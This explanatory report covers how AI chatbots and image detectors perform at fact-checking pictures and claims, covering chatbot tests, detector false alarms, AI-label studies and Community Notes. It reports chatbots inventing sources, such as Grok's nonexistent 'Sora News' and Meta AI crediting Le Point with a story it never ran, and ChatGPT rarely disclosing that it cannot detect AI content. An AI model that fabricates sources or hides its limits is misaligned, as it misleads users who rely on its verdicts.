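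A published fact check can help chatbots give better answers, as Full Fact's second round of questions shows. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture gave a corrected answer after Full Fact's article appeared, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's work when correcting other mistakes. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar pattern with text claims. Models that relied on built-in knowledge had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and high-quality, curated evidence helped more than extended reasoning or ordinary web search.

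The corrections weren't reliable, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In another case, Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Chatbots are also least likely to find a fact-check in the first hours after a post appears, when many people are deciding whether to share it.

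### AI-made and altered pictures

A chatbot may fail to recognise a picture made with its own company's software. In November 2025, AFP's *AI's blind spot* described an image that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode wrongly identified it as authentic. AFP traced the image to a web developer who had made it with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. AFP also found that Gemini and Copilot had identified a Gemini-generated picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as authentic.

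These failures are unsurprising because the chatbot and the image generator are separate systems. A chatbot does not have a record of every picture the generator has made for other people, so it needs either visible signs of generation or a separate tool that reads a watermark. In *AI Fools Itself*, a report for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) removed the visible watermark from five Nano Banana Pro images, and Gemini still recognised all five. Google's spokesperson pointed to the app's tool for detecting SynthID watermarks.

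Gemini did much worse with another company's output. Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 videos with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermarks and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Gemini failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 78% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Grok in 95%, counting refusals as failures. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. Grok described one video that still had its visible watermark as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

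An altered photo poses a different problem because most of what it shows is true. On 24 September 2026, Donald Trump held a state dinner for Xi Jinping at the White House. By the next morning, a photo was circulating in which Elon Musk seemed to be balancing cutlery on his finger at the table. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, traced it to a Getty Images photo by Kevin Dietsch that someone had altered.

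Novak asked four chatbots about the altered version. Grok called it real and, when asked again, replied that "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event". Those details matched because the picture was an altered photo of that event, but they were no evidence about the cutlery. ChatGPT and Gemini both called the picture fake, with Gemini citing a fork and spoon that seemed to have fused. Copilot replied that there wasn't enough evidence to decide, which was unhelpful but not misleading. A test with one picture can't rank the chatbots, but Grok's answer shows a mistake to watch for, which is treating accurate details about an event as proof of the one in dispute.

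People who use specialised detectors still need to ask what changed in an image. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test in which NewsGuard took 15 authentic images of the Iran war and used AI tools to make two edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike to a photo of a ship. The table shows how many images in each group of 15 the detectors flagged as AI-generated.

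| Detector | Authentic images | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

NewsGuard gives both a count of nine and a rate of 73% for Hive's heavy edits, but 73% would be 11. With either figure, the two detectors that never flagged an authentic image missed many of the edits that changed an image's meaning. AI or Not caught every heavy edit but also flagged 13 images with only cosmetic changes. Someone who read "AI-generated" as "false" would have rejected those 13, even though they still showed what the originals showed.

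People have already used such results to discredit real footage. When Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death, users on X shared a Hive score of 96.9% as proof that the video was fake. Blachez and colleagues found that other images of the café confirmed the video was authentic. They suggest that a filter or light edit blurred the background and triggered the score.

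### A better result with foreign propaganda

Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. In July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the premise.

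The scoring was fairly strict. An answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI presented the story as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the numbers.

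The difference from the Tow Center and Full Fact tests is mostly in the task. NPR asked its questions in words, and none required a chatbot to examine or trace a picture. The stories had already spread on websites, and NewsGuard had fact-checked them, so searching for the question's words could often lead to reporting on the same story. With a new picture, a chatbot has no such words to search for. NPR also reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as they often are just after an event.

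The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search links did, and the AI summaries above search results did worse than either. So a chatbot may be a good place to start for checking whether a reported event happened. NPR's result doesn't cover whether the attached photo shows that event.

### How people use an AI's verdict

An accurate AI can improve people's judgments of image-headline pairs while they use it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, had 80 people discuss such pairs with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%, but returned to 60% when they then judged new pairs alone.

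*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), from the same research group, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged four pairs, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again and then judged new pairs without help. Discussion raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new pairs fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because participants did worse on fake pairs.

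The results are better evidence that people didn't learn to spot fakes during a month of AI use than that they got permanently worse at it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which wasn't statistically significant. The larger fall appeared only in judgments made straight after a chatbot session, when people may have been tired or still expecting help. Every participant used the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how accuracy would have changed without it.

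The chatbot was also unusually reliable. Rani and colleagues began with 55 items from MiRAGeNews and removed the six that the system misclassified, so it was right about all the rest. Participants who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 81% of conversations. Nobody knows how many would have followed the chatbot to a wrong answer, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose people start at 60% accuracy and an AI persuades them at that same 81% rate whether it is right or wrong. An AI that was always right would raise their accuracy to about 92%. One that was right on 49 of the 55 original items would raise it to about 83%, but most people would end up wrong on the six items it misclassified.

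Labels on AI-generated images can mislead people even when every label is correct. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU social media posts with true and false claims. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones. One group saw no labels, one saw every AI image labelled "AI-Generated", and one saw a third of the posts mislabelled.

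"AI-Generated" labels helped slightly with the posts they were meant for. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made photos. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as some assurance that it was true. That is a bad rule for out-of-context photos, which are genuine and so never get the label.

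Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with *d′*, which is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who can't tell true claims from false ones has a *d′* of 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general leaning towards "true" or "false", accuracy would fall from about 59% to 58%. This harm is small, and it matters mainly because lawmakers expect labels to help.

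Many people in the study also suspected labeling errors that didn't exist. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67.3% reported noticing AI images without a label, and 48.9% thought that some human-made images had a false label, though the wording of the questions may have encouraged these answers. However, labels didn't reduce belief in true claims with human-made photos. Together with the stable accuracy on real news in the month-long study, this suggests that AI checks don't automatically make people distrust real pictures. A specific false alarm, like the Hive score for Netanyahu's video, is a clearer danger because people who already want to reject a picture can cite it.

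A wrong verdict can also gain support as it spreads. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) points out that when users publicly post judgments that rely on AI, later users learn from them. If 20 people comment "fake" under a photo because they all read the same Grok reply, a newcomer sees 20 opinions that rest on one piece of evidence.

### Community Notes on images

Community Notes give readers a written correction with context, which a bare label lacks. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews research in which people who saw notes identified misleading posts more accurately and trusted the notes more than flags without explanations. This held across political beliefs.

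Notes also seem to slow the spread of misleading images. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each of the 6,757 posts where a note appeared with posts that had spread similarly up to that moment but displayed no note. After a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts than expected. The reductions tended to be larger for posts with images or video than for text-only posts, and when the note's writer cited altered media.

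Over a post's whole life, however, notes reduced reposts by only 11.6%. The gap between 46.1% and 11.6% implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, a larger study from the University of Giessen, puts the reduction after a note appears at 61.2% and also finds that notes often miss the early, most viral stage. But one analysis in the 2025 review found no effect on engagement.

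Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* explains that a contributor can mark a note as being about a post's image, and the platform then shows the note on other posts where software finds the same image. The platform deliberately keeps the matching strict, so it misses some copies. ProPublica reviewed 2,000 debunked posts about the Israel-Hamas war and found that about 80% had no note, and that some images had a note in one post but not in others.

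A note that appears wherever an image is posted has to be true under any caption. "This photo shows Eastbrook eleven years ago" is true under both a false post about Harrow and the newspaper's original story, but "This post is false" would be wrong under the newspaper's story. Contributors therefore need to describe the picture's origin in this note and judge any particular caption in a separate one.

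### What a responsible verdict states

"Is this real?" is a poor question to ask about a picture because it can mean several things. The café video was real in the sense that mattered, even if someone had applied a filter. A person or program giving a verdict should state the claim judged, the finding, the evidence, the remaining uncertainty and what nobody checked. The table does this for the state dinner photo and for an invented Harrow flood photo that has no earlier copy.

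| Part of the verdict | State dinner photo | Flood photo |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This photo shows Musk balancing cutlery at the White House on 24 September 2026 | This photo shows Harrow this morning |
| Finding | False, because someone altered the photo | Unverified |
| Evidence | Getty's original, with a link | Local reports confirm a flood, but none contains the photo |
| Uncertainty | Very little about the alteration, but its maker is unknown | The photo could be new, old or AI-generated |
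| Not checked | Whether Musk did this at another moment that evening | The original file, closed chat groups, a match with street-level images |

Readers need evidence they can open. A link to the Getty photo lets anyone compare the two pictures, but Copilot's account of its metadata check and three image searches gave readers nothing to inspect. The linked page is worth reading too, because NPR cites research in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources.

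Uncertainty should appear next to the finding. A reader who stopped after two paragraphs of Meta AI's answer would have missed its warning about the soldiers in France. Giving the reason for the doubt also helps, because a fact-checker can work out what to try next from "the search found no earlier copy" but not from "this appears to be real".

A chatbot's list of what it didn't check matters most when the rest of its answer sounds complete. If it received a link but couldn't open the picture, it should state that first, because every later sentence about the picture would be a guess.
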